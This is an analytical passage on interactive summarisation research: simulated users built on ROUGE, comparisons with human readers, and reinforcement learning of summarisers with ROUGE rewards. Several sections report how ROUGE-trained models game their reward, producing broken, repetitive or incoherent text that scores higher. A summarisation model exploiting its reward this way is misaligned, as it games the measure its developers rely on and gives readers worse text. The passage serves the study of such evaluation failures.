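The second phase uses reinforcement learning to build a new summary sentence by sentence. This summary doesn't have to be one of the 10,000. The program's reward at the end is the share of all the summaries that the learned ranking places below the finished one, so a summary ranked above 90% of the others gets a reward of 0.9.

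The learning method, *temporal-difference learning* (TD), estimates how promising each draft is. After adding a sentence, it moves the estimate for the old draft towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end it moves the last estimate towards the actual reward. It then favours sentences that lead to promising drafts. Gao and colleagues ran it for 5,000 practice summaries per topic, which took less than a minute. The user answers no questions in this phase, because the learned ranking supplies all the rewards.

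APRIL's main competitor was SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), which learns directly from each answer and then discards it. SPPI also tends to present users with pairs of summaries that are far apart in quality, which separates good summaries from bad ones quickly but finds the best one slowly. In other language tasks, SPPI had needed hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a perfect simulated user.

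### Ten answers and a hundred

These are APRIL's average results on DUC 2004. Each cell lists ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, followed by the U* calculated from those averages using the formula. Gao and colleagues published the ROUGE scores but not the U* values.

| Simulated user | After 10 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | .410 / .116 / .149 (2.23) | .415 / .118 / .151 (2.26) |
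| Constant noise, *c* = 0.1 | .403 / .111 / .145 (2.17) | .411 / .117 / .151 (2.25) |
| Constant noise, *c* = 0.3 | .394 / .104 / .138 (2.08) | .404 / .114 / .146 (2.19) |
| Logistic noise, *m* = 0.3 | .398 / .108 / .141 (2.12) | .407 / .112 / .147 (2.19) |
| Logistic noise, *m* = 1 | .388 / .102 / .134 (2.03) | .391 / .101 / .136 (2.05) |

Without any answers, TD scored .372, .086 and .122, which gives a U* of 1.86. Ten answers from a perfect user raised this to 2.23, and ninety more added only 0.03. When the program used U* itself as the reward, it reached 2.97. The first ten answers therefore closed about a third of the gap between 1.86 and 2.97.

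SPPI did much worse than APRIL. With a perfect user, it reached a ROUGE-1 of .378 after ten answers and .392 after a hundred, which was still below APRIL's score after ten. With the noisier users, SPPI often did no better after ten answers than with none.

Ten answers from the noisiest user hardly improved the ranking but still raised U* by 0.17. This can happen because the agreement figures cover all 10,000 summaries, while the search mainly needs the best ones to be near the top. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (Simpson, Gao and Gurevych, 2019) tested how much the rest of the ranking matters by training the same kind of summariser on the true U*, but giving all summaries below a certain rank the same low reward. The final ROUGE scores improved as more summaries were given the low reward, up to about 90% of them.

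### How the weights decide a winner

The result with U* as the reward comes from a test of the search method alone. Gao and colleagues compared TD on DUC 2004 with the integer programming result from P.V.S. and Meyer:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD, rewarded with U* | .484 | .184 | .199 | 2.97 |
| Integer programming, maximising ROUGE-2 | .470 | .212 | .185 | 2.99 |

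They concluded that reinforcement learning has the advantage because TD is ahead on two of the three scores. The last column, which is not in their paper, applies their formula to the published scores. Integer programming scores slightly higher on this measure, U*, even though only TD was trained to maximise it. On these averages, APRIL's simulated user would therefore prefer integer programming's output.

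A difference of 0.02 is too small to show that integer programming is better. The comparison may also be unfair to TD, because P.V.S. and Meyer optimised a separate summary for each reference, which is easier than writing one summary to suit several. But the example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Without weights, the three scores add up to .867 for both methods, and changing the ROUGE-2 divisor from 0.22 to 0.27 would put TD ahead.

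The table also shows that two of the divisors are not true upper limits, because TD scored higher than both. P.V.S. and Meyer maximised only ROUGE-2, and those divisors are the scores the resulting summaries got on the other two measures.

Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), largely the same group, changed the formula in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*. They dropped ROUGE-SU4 and defined U* as ROUGE-1 + 2 × ROUGE-2, doubling ROUGE-2 because the best extractive summaries usually score about half as much on it as on ROUGE-1. They again chose weights to balance the scores rather than deriving them from readers' choices. With this formula, integer programming beats TD by .894 to .852.

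### ROUGE as both user and judge

These simulations use ROUGE both to determine which summary the user prefers and to measure how good the final summary is. A rising score therefore means that the program has recovered some of U* from the answers, not that a reader would be more satisfied.

Suppose the simulated user preferred whichever summary had more commas, and the researchers judged the results by counting commas. A good learning method would pass this test too, and would probably beat SPPI. Its success would be evidence about the method, but not about whether commas matter to readers.

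The simulation is still a useful test of learning from a handful of choices, because the learning program has no access to the reference summaries behind those choices. It shows that APRIL needs far fewer answers than SPPI, which might well hold for users with other tastes. However, the simulated user may be unusually easy for APRIL to learn from, because the program describes summaries by their word pairs and much of U* depends on word pairs. A reader who cared about sentence order would be harder to learn from, because a list of word pairs contains almost no information about it.

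Simpson and colleagues also ranked answers to questions from the website Stack Exchange, where the asker can mark one answer as accepted, which provides a check independent of ROUGE. Before any feedback from a simulated user, a model based on the language model BERT put the accepted answer first more often than an older model called COALA did, for example 62% of the time against 53% for questions about travel. But when they used ROUGE to score each model's top five answers, COALA did better on all three topics they tested. They explain that BERT captures meaning better and gives less weight to shared words. The two measures are not fully comparable, since one covers only the first answer and the other covers the top five, but ROUGE alone would have made COALA look like the better model.

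### Seven readers and three topics

Gao and colleagues also had people judge the summaries. They picked one topic at random from each of DUC 2001, 2002 and 2004, and ran APRIL and SPPI with ten queries each to the perfect oracle. Seven fluent English speakers read two background texts on each topic, compared the two summaries and rated both from 1 to 5. All seven preferred APRIL's summary on all three topics. On the DUC 2002 topic, the average ratings were 4.14 for APRIL and 2.14 for SPPI.

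This evidence comes from outside the loop and consistently favours APRIL, so APRIL probably wasn't raising ROUGE at the expense of everything readers care about. But the 21 choices cover only three pairs of summaries, so they are weak evidence of how often APRIL would win on other topics.

The readers also didn't answer any of APRIL's questions. The perfect oracle did, and the readers only judged the resulting summaries, so the test could not show whether APRIL adapts to a particular person. The readers compared APRIL's summaries only with those from SPPI, which gains little from ten answers. Gao and colleagues did not show them a summary that TD had made without any answers, so the test also could not show how much the questions contributed. They say the logical next step is a larger study that compares summaries before and after the interaction.

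The readers' choices also don't show that the summaries were good. The DUC 2002 topic was the Booker Prize, a British award for fiction. APRIL's summary begins with Peter Carey winning for *Oscar and Lucinda* in 1988, then names *The Remains of the Day*, the 1989 winner, as the bookmakers' favourite. Each sentence comes from a real article, but together they seem to describe the same contest. Readers gave this summary an average of 4.14 out of 5. They could have noticed the problem only if they knew the prize's history or remembered it from the background texts, and U* had no way to detect it.

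### Later simulated users

Other researchers adopted the design, usually using ROUGE both to simulate the user and to evaluate the summaries. Simpson and colleagues, who include two of APRIL's three authors, used the same U* formula with the same divisors. They say earlier work found that the formula correlated well with human preferences, and cite P.V.S. and Meyer. That paper supplied only the scores on which the divisors are based. It does not contain the formula, and P.V.S. and Meyer did not collect any human preferences.

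Their simulated user is a logistic noisy oracle with a noise setting of 1, on a scale where U* runs from 0 to 10. It picks the summary with the higher U* 66% of the time, a rate they chose to match the accuracy of the real readers in the 2019 user study. If they rescaled U* in the same way as the 2019 article, a setting of 1 corresponds to *m* = 0.3 on APRIL's original scale. The same noise setting can therefore mean very different amounts of noise in different papers.

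Simpson and colleagues changed how the program chooses its questions. APRIL asks about summaries with a probability near one half, but a mediocre summary can stay there however often the user judges it, so APRIL keeps asking about mediocre summaries. Simpson and colleagues used a model that tracks how much the user's answers have already revealed about each summary. Their best method asks the user to compare the summary currently rated best with the one that has the greatest expected improvement over it. After 20 answers on DUC 2004, it reached a ROUGE-1 of .419, against .390 for APRIL's way of choosing questions in the same experiment.

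They defend the simulation by pointing out that real people wrote the reference summaries, so the simulated preferences do come from individuals. But writing a summary is a different task from choosing between two that someone else wrote. They acknowledge that real users may make systematic errors as well as random ones, and that the method still needs testing with real users.

In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) simulated users choosing between summaries of US bills, Reddit posts and Japanese news. The simulated user picks the summary with the higher ROUGE score, except that with probability 0.1 it picks at random. They found that the summariser learns faster when it reuses well-chosen documents from earlier training. On the Reddit posts, after 64 answers from the simulated user, ROUGE-1 was 28.6 out of 100 with this method and 26.0 without it. Because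 the users were simulated and all the results are ROUGE scores, the paper offers no evidence about human readers.

*A Personalized Reinforcement Learning Summarization Service for Learning Structure from Unstructured Data* (2023) is closer to P.V.S. and Meyer's design, because its simulated preferences are the concepts that appear in the reference summary. The paper reports that ROUGE rose with the amount of feedback, "as expected". The rise is unsurprising, since each answer reveals more of the reference summary, which ROUGE compares the output with.

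Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak (2024), in *SumRecom*, asked users to compare concepts, such as "cancer treatment" and "cancer symptoms", because comparing whole summaries takes more effort. A simulated expert then judges the summaries, using yet another formula:

V = 0.8 × ROUGE-1 + 0.5 × ROUGE-2 − 0.25 × redundancy

This formula does penalise repetition, because redundancy measures how similar a summary's sentences are to each other. But a point of ROUGE-2 is now worth only 0.6 points of ROUGE-1, compared with 2.1 in APRIL. The program that learns to predict V also takes ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as inputs, so it is partly predicting the scores from themselves. Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak report that adding these inputs improved the final summaries, which they again measured with ROUGE.

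The SumRecom paper reports better ROUGE scores for SumRecom than for APRIL, but the comparison is doubtful. On DUC 2004, it lists a ROUGE-1 of .382 for SumRecom and .373 for APRIL. Gao and colleagues had reported .410 for APRIL after ten answers from a perfect user, and .372 for the same summariser before any answers.

SumRecom's test with people was closer to real use than APRIL's. Fifteen crowd workers compared concepts themselves, and the system wrote summaries based on their answers. When they saw their own summary next to four general ones, 83% chose their own. This supports adapting a summary to its reader, but it doesn't show that the simulated expert's formula matches what people want.

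*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces ROUGE in this role with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 has to compare two summaries of a forum post in one sentence, then choose the one that better covers the most important points without unimportant detail. It has to choose even if neither is very good. Its prompt contains no reference summary.

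## Testing the simulated user against real readers

In 2018 Gao and colleagues assumed that readers prefer summaries with a higher U*, and chose the noise settings of their simulated users without any data from readers. For their longer 2019 article, they tested this on 12 native or fluent English speakers from their university. They wanted to know whether people find comparing summaries easier than marking word pairs, and whether people agree with U* more often when the two summaries' U* scores are further apart. They call the second idea the *wider-gap-less-noise* hypothesis.

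### Ten pairs of summaries

The summaries covered two news topics from DUC 2001 and 2002, one of them the Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas. Because the events were years old, each reader first read two 200-word background texts. The reader then chose the summary with more important information from each of ten pairs, and marked the important word pairs in five other summaries.

Gao and colleagues picked the pairs by their gap in U*, on the scale where an ideal summary scores about 10. Four pairs had a gap of about 1, three a gap of 3, two a gap of 5 and one a gap of 7. Each of the 12 readers judged all ten pairs, which gave 120 choices.

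Readers took 43 seconds on average to compare two summaries, and 102 seconds to mark the word pairs in one. They also rated comparing as more user-friendly, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.4. But a comparison only shows which of two summaries is better, while a marked summary gave the system about seven word pairs, so the study leaves open which kind of feedback improves a system more per minute. At 43 seconds each, the hundred comparisons in APRIL's longer simulations would take a real reader 72 minutes for one 100-word summary.

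### Fitting the noise

Readers agreed with U* more often as the gap widened. The shape of the curve resembled the logistic noisy oracle from 2018, so Gao and colleagues looked for the noise setting *m* that made the readers' choices most probable. The answer was *m* = 2.14. Putting the four gaps into the formula gives these probabilities:

| Gap in U* | Pairs in the study | Fitted user picks the higher U* |
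|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 91% |
| 7 | 1 | 96% |

The article prints two of the pairs, both about Thomas. In one, the summaries score 5.02 and 3.99, a gap of 1.03:

P(higher U* chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.03/2.14)) = 0.618

Seven of the 12 readers, or 58%, chose the summary with the higher score. In the other pair, the scores are 6.52 and 1.46, a gap of 5.06:

P(higher U* chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5.06/2.14)) = 0.914

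All 12 readers chose the higher-scoring summary, even though it repeats a sentence. The other summary was easy to beat because much of it consists of radio and television listings for the hearings.

In 2018 an ideal summary scored about 3 instead of 10, so the fitted noise on that scale is 2.14 × 3/10, or about 0.64. This lies between the two values that Gao and colleagues had assumed, 0.3 and 1, so their guesses were reasonable. The earlier results for those two users probably bracket the results that a user with the fitted noise would have produced.

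### What the fitted curve leaves open

The study is good evidence that U* is related to what readers consider important, because agreement would otherwise have stayed near 50% at every gap. The curve also helps explain why ROUGE did worse in Zopf's test, where it was right on at most 67% of pairs. The fitted user reaches 67% at a gap of about 1.5. Summaries from competing systems are often closer together than the pairs in this study, six of which were 3 or more points apart.

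However, the logistic formula makes the summary with the higher U* more likely to be chosen, whatever the value of *m*. Fitting *m* therefore measures the amount of noise only if the rest of the formula is right.

The formula also treats every disagreement as a random error. Five of the 12 readers preferred the lower-scoring summary in the closer Thomas pair. They may have been nearly indifferent, or they may have wanted different information and would have made the same choice again. Repeating the question would help distinguish these explanations, but the article reports no such test. Simpson and colleagues expect users' choices in real applications to differ often from any fixed standard, because users adapt a system to their own needs. If so, the formula counts as noise some preferences that an interactive summariser should learn.

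The right-hand end of the curve depends on three pairs, two with a gap of 5 and one with a gap of 7. Having 12 people judge each pair makes that pair's result more reliable but doesn't show what would happen with other pairs. The study also didn't compare U* with other scores. Plain ROUGE-1, or the three scores with different weights, might have produced a similar curve, so the result doesn't support the particular weights in U*.

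The kind of summary tested matters most for anyone who wants to use U* as a training target. The printed examples are strings of sentences that look randomly selected from the articles, and they often differ widely. Readers had to judge which content was important, so their choices are weak evidence about readability. In the invented example about the minister, the fitted user would choose "minister resigned after a vote" over the scrambled "vote resigned after the minister" only 62% of the time, while a real reader would almost always choose the first.

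The study also didn't test summaries optimised for ROUGE. The four printed summaries score between 1.46 and 6.52, whereas a summariser trained directly on U* can reach about 9. Readers' choices among low- and mid-scoring extracts don't establish that they would also prefer a summary scoring 9 to one scoring 8.

### A realistic user in the simulations

The finding that readers' answers are less noisy when two summaries differ more in quality changed how APRIL chooses its questions. The 2018 version used the summaries whose quality was most uncertain. Gao and colleagues changed this in the 2019 version, which keeps one summary from the previous question and adds the one whose word pairs differ most from it. Two such summaries are more likely to be far apart in quality, and the reader has only one new summary to read per question.

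They then repeated the simulations with the fitted user. These are the average results on DUC 2001 for the best version of APRIL, which uses a small neural network to estimate how promising each draft is. The last column applies the U* formula to the published averages, on the scale up to 10:

| Reward for the summariser | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from no answers | .325 | .069 | .100 | 5.2 |
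| Learned from 10 answers | .339 | .075 | .106 | 5.5 |
| Learned from 100 answers | .357 | .086 | .115 | 6.0 |
| U* itself | .452 | .169 | .177 | 9.0 |

After a hundred answers, APRIL reached a ROUGE-1 of .357, a quarter of the way from its score with no answers to the score from using U* itself. Measured by U*, it had closed a fifth of the gap. The 2018 version, with the perfect oracle, had reached the same ROUGE-1 on these topics after ten answers. The two versions differ in other ways, but realistic noise clearly makes learning much slower. APRIL still did better than SPPI, which went from .323 to .325 after a hundred answers.

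The bottleneck was the learned ranking. Even after a hundred answers, the rank correlation between the program's estimates and U* was only about .32, where 1 would be a perfect match. The summariser itself could find high-scoring summaries, as the last row of the table shows.

The average U* is 0.76 higher after a hundred answers than after none. According to the fitted formula, the simulated user would prefer the improved summary only 59% of the time at that gap. After ten answers, the figure is 54%.

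### Seven readers answer the questions themselves

In the 2018 test, the perfect oracle had answered APRIL's questions. This time Gao and colleagues asked seven readers to answer ten questions each on three randomly chosen topics. Each reader then compared the summary based on their own answers with one that APRIL had made without any answers. The percentages for readers correspond to six, five and four people out of seven:

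| Topic | Readers preferring the interactive summary | Simulated user preferring it | Average change in U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin | 86% | 66% | +1.65 |
| Impeachment of Bill Clinton | 71% | 61% | +1.08 |
| John Lennon | 57% | 43% | −0.75 |

Across the three topics, readers preferred the interactive summary in 15 of 21 cases. If they had chosen at random, a result at least that high would occur about 4% of the time. This is encouraging for APRIL, and more direct evidence than the 2018 test because real people's answers shaped the summaries. But three topics are too few to show how often the questions would help on others.

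On the Lennon topic, the interactive summaries had a lower average U*, yet 57% of the choices favoured them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the ROUGE-based U* and readers' real judgement. That is plausible, but 57% is only four of seven readers, and the simulated user's 43% corresponds to three. If seven readers behaved exactly like the simulated user, four or more would favour the interactive summaries about a third of the time.

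On the other two topics, readers also preferred the interactive summaries more often than the simulated user did. One possible reason is that U* compares a summary with references written by experts, while these summaries followed each reader's own answers. A reader who cared less about the experts' choice of facts could be happier with a summary that scored lower. If that happened here, U* underestimated the benefit of asking people questions, but the study is too small to tell.

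In another test, seven readers compared six of these interactive summaries with six from SPPI, which had learned from two other people's answers. Readers preferred APRIL's summaries 50%, 82% and 75% of the time on the three topics, in the order of the table. The simulated user's figures were again lower, at 40%, 75% and 60%. On the Lennon topic, readers gave APRIL's summaries an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 and SPPI's 2.3. One of the APRIL summaries on that topic places "I believe in fairies, the myths, dragons" directly before "Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, asked the crowd." Readers will evidently rate a summary fairly well for content, or prefer it to a weaker one, even if the text is incoherent.

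### A correlation from three topics

Gao and colleagues also calculated Pearson's correlation between the readers' percentages and the simulated user's. It was .953 in the test against summaries without interaction and .974 in the test against SPPI. They say this confirms that the simulated user is valid, but they calculated each correlation from only three points, one per topic.

Three points often lie close to a straight line by chance. The article gives a p-value of .197 for the first correlation, so if the two sets of percentages were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would turn up about one time in five. With three points, a correlation has to exceed .996 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The second correlation, with a p-value of .145, doesn't pass it either.

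A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the two sets of numbers are. In the first test, the simulated user's percentages were 11 to 20 points too low. Subtracting another 20 points from each would leave the correlation at .953. The figures are compatible with a useful simulated user, but they add very little to the evidence from the 120 choices.

### Later comparisons of simulated and real users

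*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book on simulated users of search and recommendation systems, argues that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. But a simulated user can consistently give answers that no reader would give, so researchers also have to compare its answers with those of real readers.

Later summarisation papers still used ROUGE to simulate the user but did not always keep the fitted noise. Nguyen and colleagues explain that people may misjudge summaries of similar quality, but their simulated user makes mistakes equally often however large the gap between the summaries. Simpson and colleagues keep the logistic formula but set the noise to 1, less than half the fitted 2.14. This gives them the 66% accuracy they wanted, but accuracy depends on which pairs the user sees. If all their pairs had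 the same gap, that gap would have to be about 0.66 to give 66% accuracy, and a user with the fitted noise would be right only 58% of the time. They also ask the user mainly about the most promising summaries, which are likely to be close in quality and therefore hard for real readers to compare.

*Evaluating Interactive Summarization* (Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real users more directly, on a different kind of system that shows a short summary of a set of news articles and adds two sentences each time the user enters or clicks a query. One simulated user clicked the system's ten suggested queries in order. Another asked for ten facts from the reference summaries, which made it an oracle much like the earlier ones. The real users were eight crowd workers who completed 153 sessions on 20 topics.

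At 250 words, the summaries from one of the two systems tested had a ROUGE-1 F1 of .400 for the oracle, .382 for the real users and .375 for the user who mechanically clicked suggestions. In the other system, the scores were .402, .379 and .374. The real users scored much closer to the user who clicked suggestions than to the oracle, so a simulation with the oracle alone would have exaggerated what people achieve with these systems.

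These users were also unusually careful. Shapira and colleagues selected them from 231 workers through a screening task and practice sessions, and told them to collect material for a journalist's overview of the topic. In an earlier trial, workers without this preparation did slightly worse than the simulated clicker on a measure of how quickly ROUGE recall rises as the summary grows. So how realistic a simulated user is depends on which real users it is meant to represent.

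The workers also rated how much useful information each response added. These ratings correlated with the relative gain in ROUGE-1 recall at .36 in one system and .33 in the other. The relationship is real but weak if ROUGE is meant to stand in for a user's reaction to a single response.

Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Query-Assisted Summarization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a summariser of this kind with ROUGE as the reward. They first tested it in simulation by replaying queries that people had entered in the older system. Its responses gained more ROUGE than the older system's but were less similar to the queries. Both differences appeared again when six crowd workers used the two systems in 111 sessions, so the replayed queries had predicted the automatic scores fairly well.

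The workers, who used both systems, rated them about the same. They scored the new system 78.9 for usability and the old one 78.6, on a scale where 68 is acceptable. They gave the new system 3.96 out of 5 for how well it answered their queries, and the old one 4.03. Shapira and colleagues suggest that users may have valued the extra information enough to make up for less relevant responses. Or they may have barely noticed either change. A simulated user with ROUGE as its utility would instead have preferred the new system.

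## Training summarisers to raise ROUGE

Jonas Sjöbergh's 2007 program beat human writers on ROUGE recall by stringing together frequent word pairs, but its output was unreadable. A real summariser could also gain ROUGE while serving readers poorly. A reader's comment on the blog post *More complaining about automatic evaluation* (hal, 2008) describes one that took part in DUC 2007. The team had tuned its settings so that each added sentence would raise ROUGE as much as possible. The system ranked in the top ten on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, the three scores APRIL's simulated user later relied on, but 27th out of 30 for avoiding repetition.

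That is one team's brief account, but the failure is easy to understand, since recall does not directly penalise repetition. The DUC system was limited to whole sentences from the articles. Neural summarisers write their own text word by word, so training them on ROUGE gives them many more ways to raise the score.

### What ordinary training leaves out

A neural summariser normally learns by predicting the next word. The training program shows it an article *x* and the start of the reference summary *y*\*, and adjusts it to give the reference's next word a higher probability. The quantity to reduce, called the *loss*, is

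L_ml = −Σ log p(*y*\*_t | *y*\*_1, …, *y*\*_{t−1}, *x*)

where the sum runs over the words of the reference. ROUGE doesn't appear anywhere in this formula, although researchers then use ROUGE to judge the result.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, give two reasons why a low loss may not lead to a high ROUGE score. During training, the summariser continues from the reference's words, but in use it continues from its own, so its errors can build up. This is called *exposure bias*, an idea they credit to a 2015 paper by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. The loss also rewards only the reference's wording. If the reference is "minister resigned after the vote", a summariser that starts with "after" is penalised for the first word, even if it goes on to write "after the vote minister resigned", which has a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

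Researchers can't just replace the loss with ROUGE, because ordinary training needs a *differentiable* target, one that responds smoothly to small adjustments. A tiny change in the summariser's probabilities usually leaves the words it picks unchanged, so ROUGE doesn't change either. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of a finished text. Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, to several text-generation tasks. Their method needed a second neural network to predict the expected reward and keep training stable. Paulus and colleagues describe its improvements over ordinary training as significant.

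### The self-critical gradient

Paulus and colleagues used a later version of REINFORCE that needs no second network. For each article, the summariser writes two summaries. One, *ŷ*, takes the most probable word at every step. The other, *y*^s, draws each word at random according to its probability. The loss compares their rewards:

L_rl = (r(*ŷ*) − r(*y*^s)) Σ log p(*y*^s_t | *y*^s_1, …, *y*^s_{t−1}, *x*)

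If the random summary has the higher reward, the bracket is negative, so reducing the loss makes that summary more probable. If it has the lower reward, training makes it less probable. The method is called *self-critical* because it compares the random summary's reward with that of the summariser's own best guess.

The reward was ROUGE-L. Suppose the reference is "minister resigned after the vote" and the summariser's best guess is the scrambled "vote resigned after the minister". The longest sequence they share is "resigned after the", so the guess scores 3/5 = 0.6. If the randomly sampled summary is "minister resigned after a vote", it scores 0.8, which is 0.2 above the best guess, so training makes it more likely. But if the sampled summary is the correct paraphrase "cabinet member quit following ballot", it scores zero. That is 0.6 below the best guess, so training makes the paraphrase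 less likely, with three times the weight it gave the other sample.

The reward is calculated for the whole randomly sampled summary, so training applies the same reward to every word in it. A stray word at the end of a high-scoring summary becomes more probable along with the rest.

### The highest ROUGE and the least readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues first trained a summariser on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles by next-word prediction. They then continued its training in two ways, with ROUGE-L alone or with a mixed loss:

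L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

They set γ to 0.9984. To see whether ROUGE gains meant better summaries, they tested the models' summaries of 100 test articles with human raters. Five raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters didn't know which model had written each summary.

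| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points, nearly six times the average improvement that Deutsch and colleagues found in published papers. It also lowered readability by 2.6 points out of 10 and relevance by 0.8. A simulated user with the utility ROUGE-1 + 2 × ROUGE-2, which APRIL's developers adopted in 2019, would still prefer the ROUGE-L model on average, because it scores 72.7, against 71.5 for the mixed model and 67.9 for next-word training.

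One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix. The ROUGE-only summary begins well but then breaks into fragments: "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ends with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.0, compared with 44.0 for the mixed model's summary and 41.6 for the one from next-word training. Paulus and colleagues found that short, broken sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the ROUGE-only summaries.

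The paper reports F1 scores, so the reward was probably F1 too, and the formula for F1 suggests why such fragments can increase it. Suppose a 50-word summary shares 20 words with a 50-word reference, for an F1 of 0.40. One more word raises F1 to 0.416 if it matches and lowers it to 0.396 if it doesn't. The gain is four times the loss, so adding a word raises F1 on average whenever it has more than a 20% chance of matching. In general, the chance has to exceed half the current F1. Common words like "in" and "and" can often meet that condition, whether or not they complete a sentence.

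ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried it, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. During testing, they barred all their models from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary. Without that rule, summaries from the models trained only on ROUGE might have been more repetitive.

The evidence that ROUGE-only training hurt readability is strong because the drop is so large. But the mixed model's lead over next-word training is only about 0.3 points on each rating, and the paper gives no margin of error. The abstract also blurs the comparison by reporting a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 and then saying that people found the model's summaries better. The ROUGE-only model got that score, while the good ratings went to the mixed model.

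The raters also weren't asked whether the summaries were true. According to the mixed model's summary of the racing article, Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense. The article said Rosberg had beaten his team-mate Hamilton only once in 11 races.

### What the second loss term protects

ROUGE-L measures whether shared words come in the same order, but not whether the words between them form a sentence. A summariser trained only on ROUGE can therefore lose, without any penalty, the ability to predict how people continue a sentence, as long as its score goes up. The next-word loss penalises this, so Paulus and colleagues added it, expecting it to make the summaries more natural.

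The next-word term can make so much difference with a weight of 0.0016 partly because only the reinforcement term is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small. The reinforcement term also changes sign from one random summary to the next, so many of its updates cancel out, while the next-word term always moves the model towards text that a person wrote.

The protection lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but by only 0.2 points on *New York Times* articles (47.03 against 47.22). Paulus and colleagues did not collect human ratings for the *New York Times* summaries.

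### Rewarding answers as well as words

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) looked for a better reward in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. They first tested possible scores against the 2017 paper's human ratings of individual summaries. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. These correlations are weak but positive, even though the model with the highest average ROUGE-L was the one people liked least.

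Their alternative measures how well a question-answering model can answer questions about the article using only the summary, so it doesn't need a reference summary. Each question is a sentence from the article with a name blanked out, for example "____ was denied his 100th race". One score measures how well the model's answers overlap with the right ones, and another is the probability it gives to the right answer. The second score had the highest correlations of all those tested, 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. It may reflect readability because the model was trained on normal text and has trouble finding answers in broken sentences.

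Scialom and colleagues then trained the same summariser with different rewards. One was ROUGE-L alone. Another was the plain sum of ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores. A third used weights fitted to the 2017 human ratings, 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for the probability score and 0.64 for the answer overlap. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
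|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next word only) | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Plain sum | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-L reward damaged summaries even more here than in 2017. They often began reasonably and then turned into nonsense. ROUGE-2 fell by 1.5 points while the other two ROUGE scores rose by more than three. Because ROUGE-2 wasn't part of the reward, tracking it would have given researchers a warning. But in the 2017 experiment, ROUGE-2 rose under ROUGE-L training, so this check can miss the problem.

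With the fitted weights, relevance rose by 0.4 points and readability hardly changed. The plain sum gave ROUGE-L more influence and lowered readability by more than a point. The fitted formula doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives 136.4 when applied to either model's average scores.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewards. The models with question-answering rewards used γ = 0.5, which gives the next-word loss much more influence than in 2017. Scialom and colleagues don't clearly state γ for the ROUGE-L model. If they kept the 2017 value, some of the gap in readability could come from the difference in the next-word loss's influence. But the two models with question-answering rewards share the same γ, so the one-point difference in readability between them must have another cause, most likely the weights.

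The question-answering scores need only the article, so the summariser can also be trained on articles without reference summaries. When Scialom and colleagues added the test articles to the training, relevance rose to 6.80, with readability at 6.89. The human-written references scored 7.40 for relevance and 7.27 for readability.

Other researchers had already tried to make up for ROUGE's weaknesses by combining rewards. In 2018 Ramakanth Pasunuru and Mohit Bansal trained a summariser with rewards for saliency (covering the important content) and entailment (writing only what follows from another text). Scialom and colleagues list its scores as 40.43 on ROUGE-1 and 18.00 on ROUGE-2. It scored lower on ROUGE-1 and higher on ROUGE-2 than the ROUGE-only model of 2017, although the summarisers also differ in other ways. Also in 2018, Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues added a reward for novelty,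 the share of a summary's word sequences that don't appear in the article. In the test on the 2017 ratings, novelty had slightly negative correlations with both readability and relevance, so rewarding it may not produce summaries that readers prefer.

### BLEU as a reward for large language models

By 2020, researchers were also training summarisers on rewards learned from human choices. But learned rewards are expensive, and *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to counting shared words, using BLEU as the reward to train large language models to follow instructions. The tasks were mostly writing requests, and only some involved summarising.

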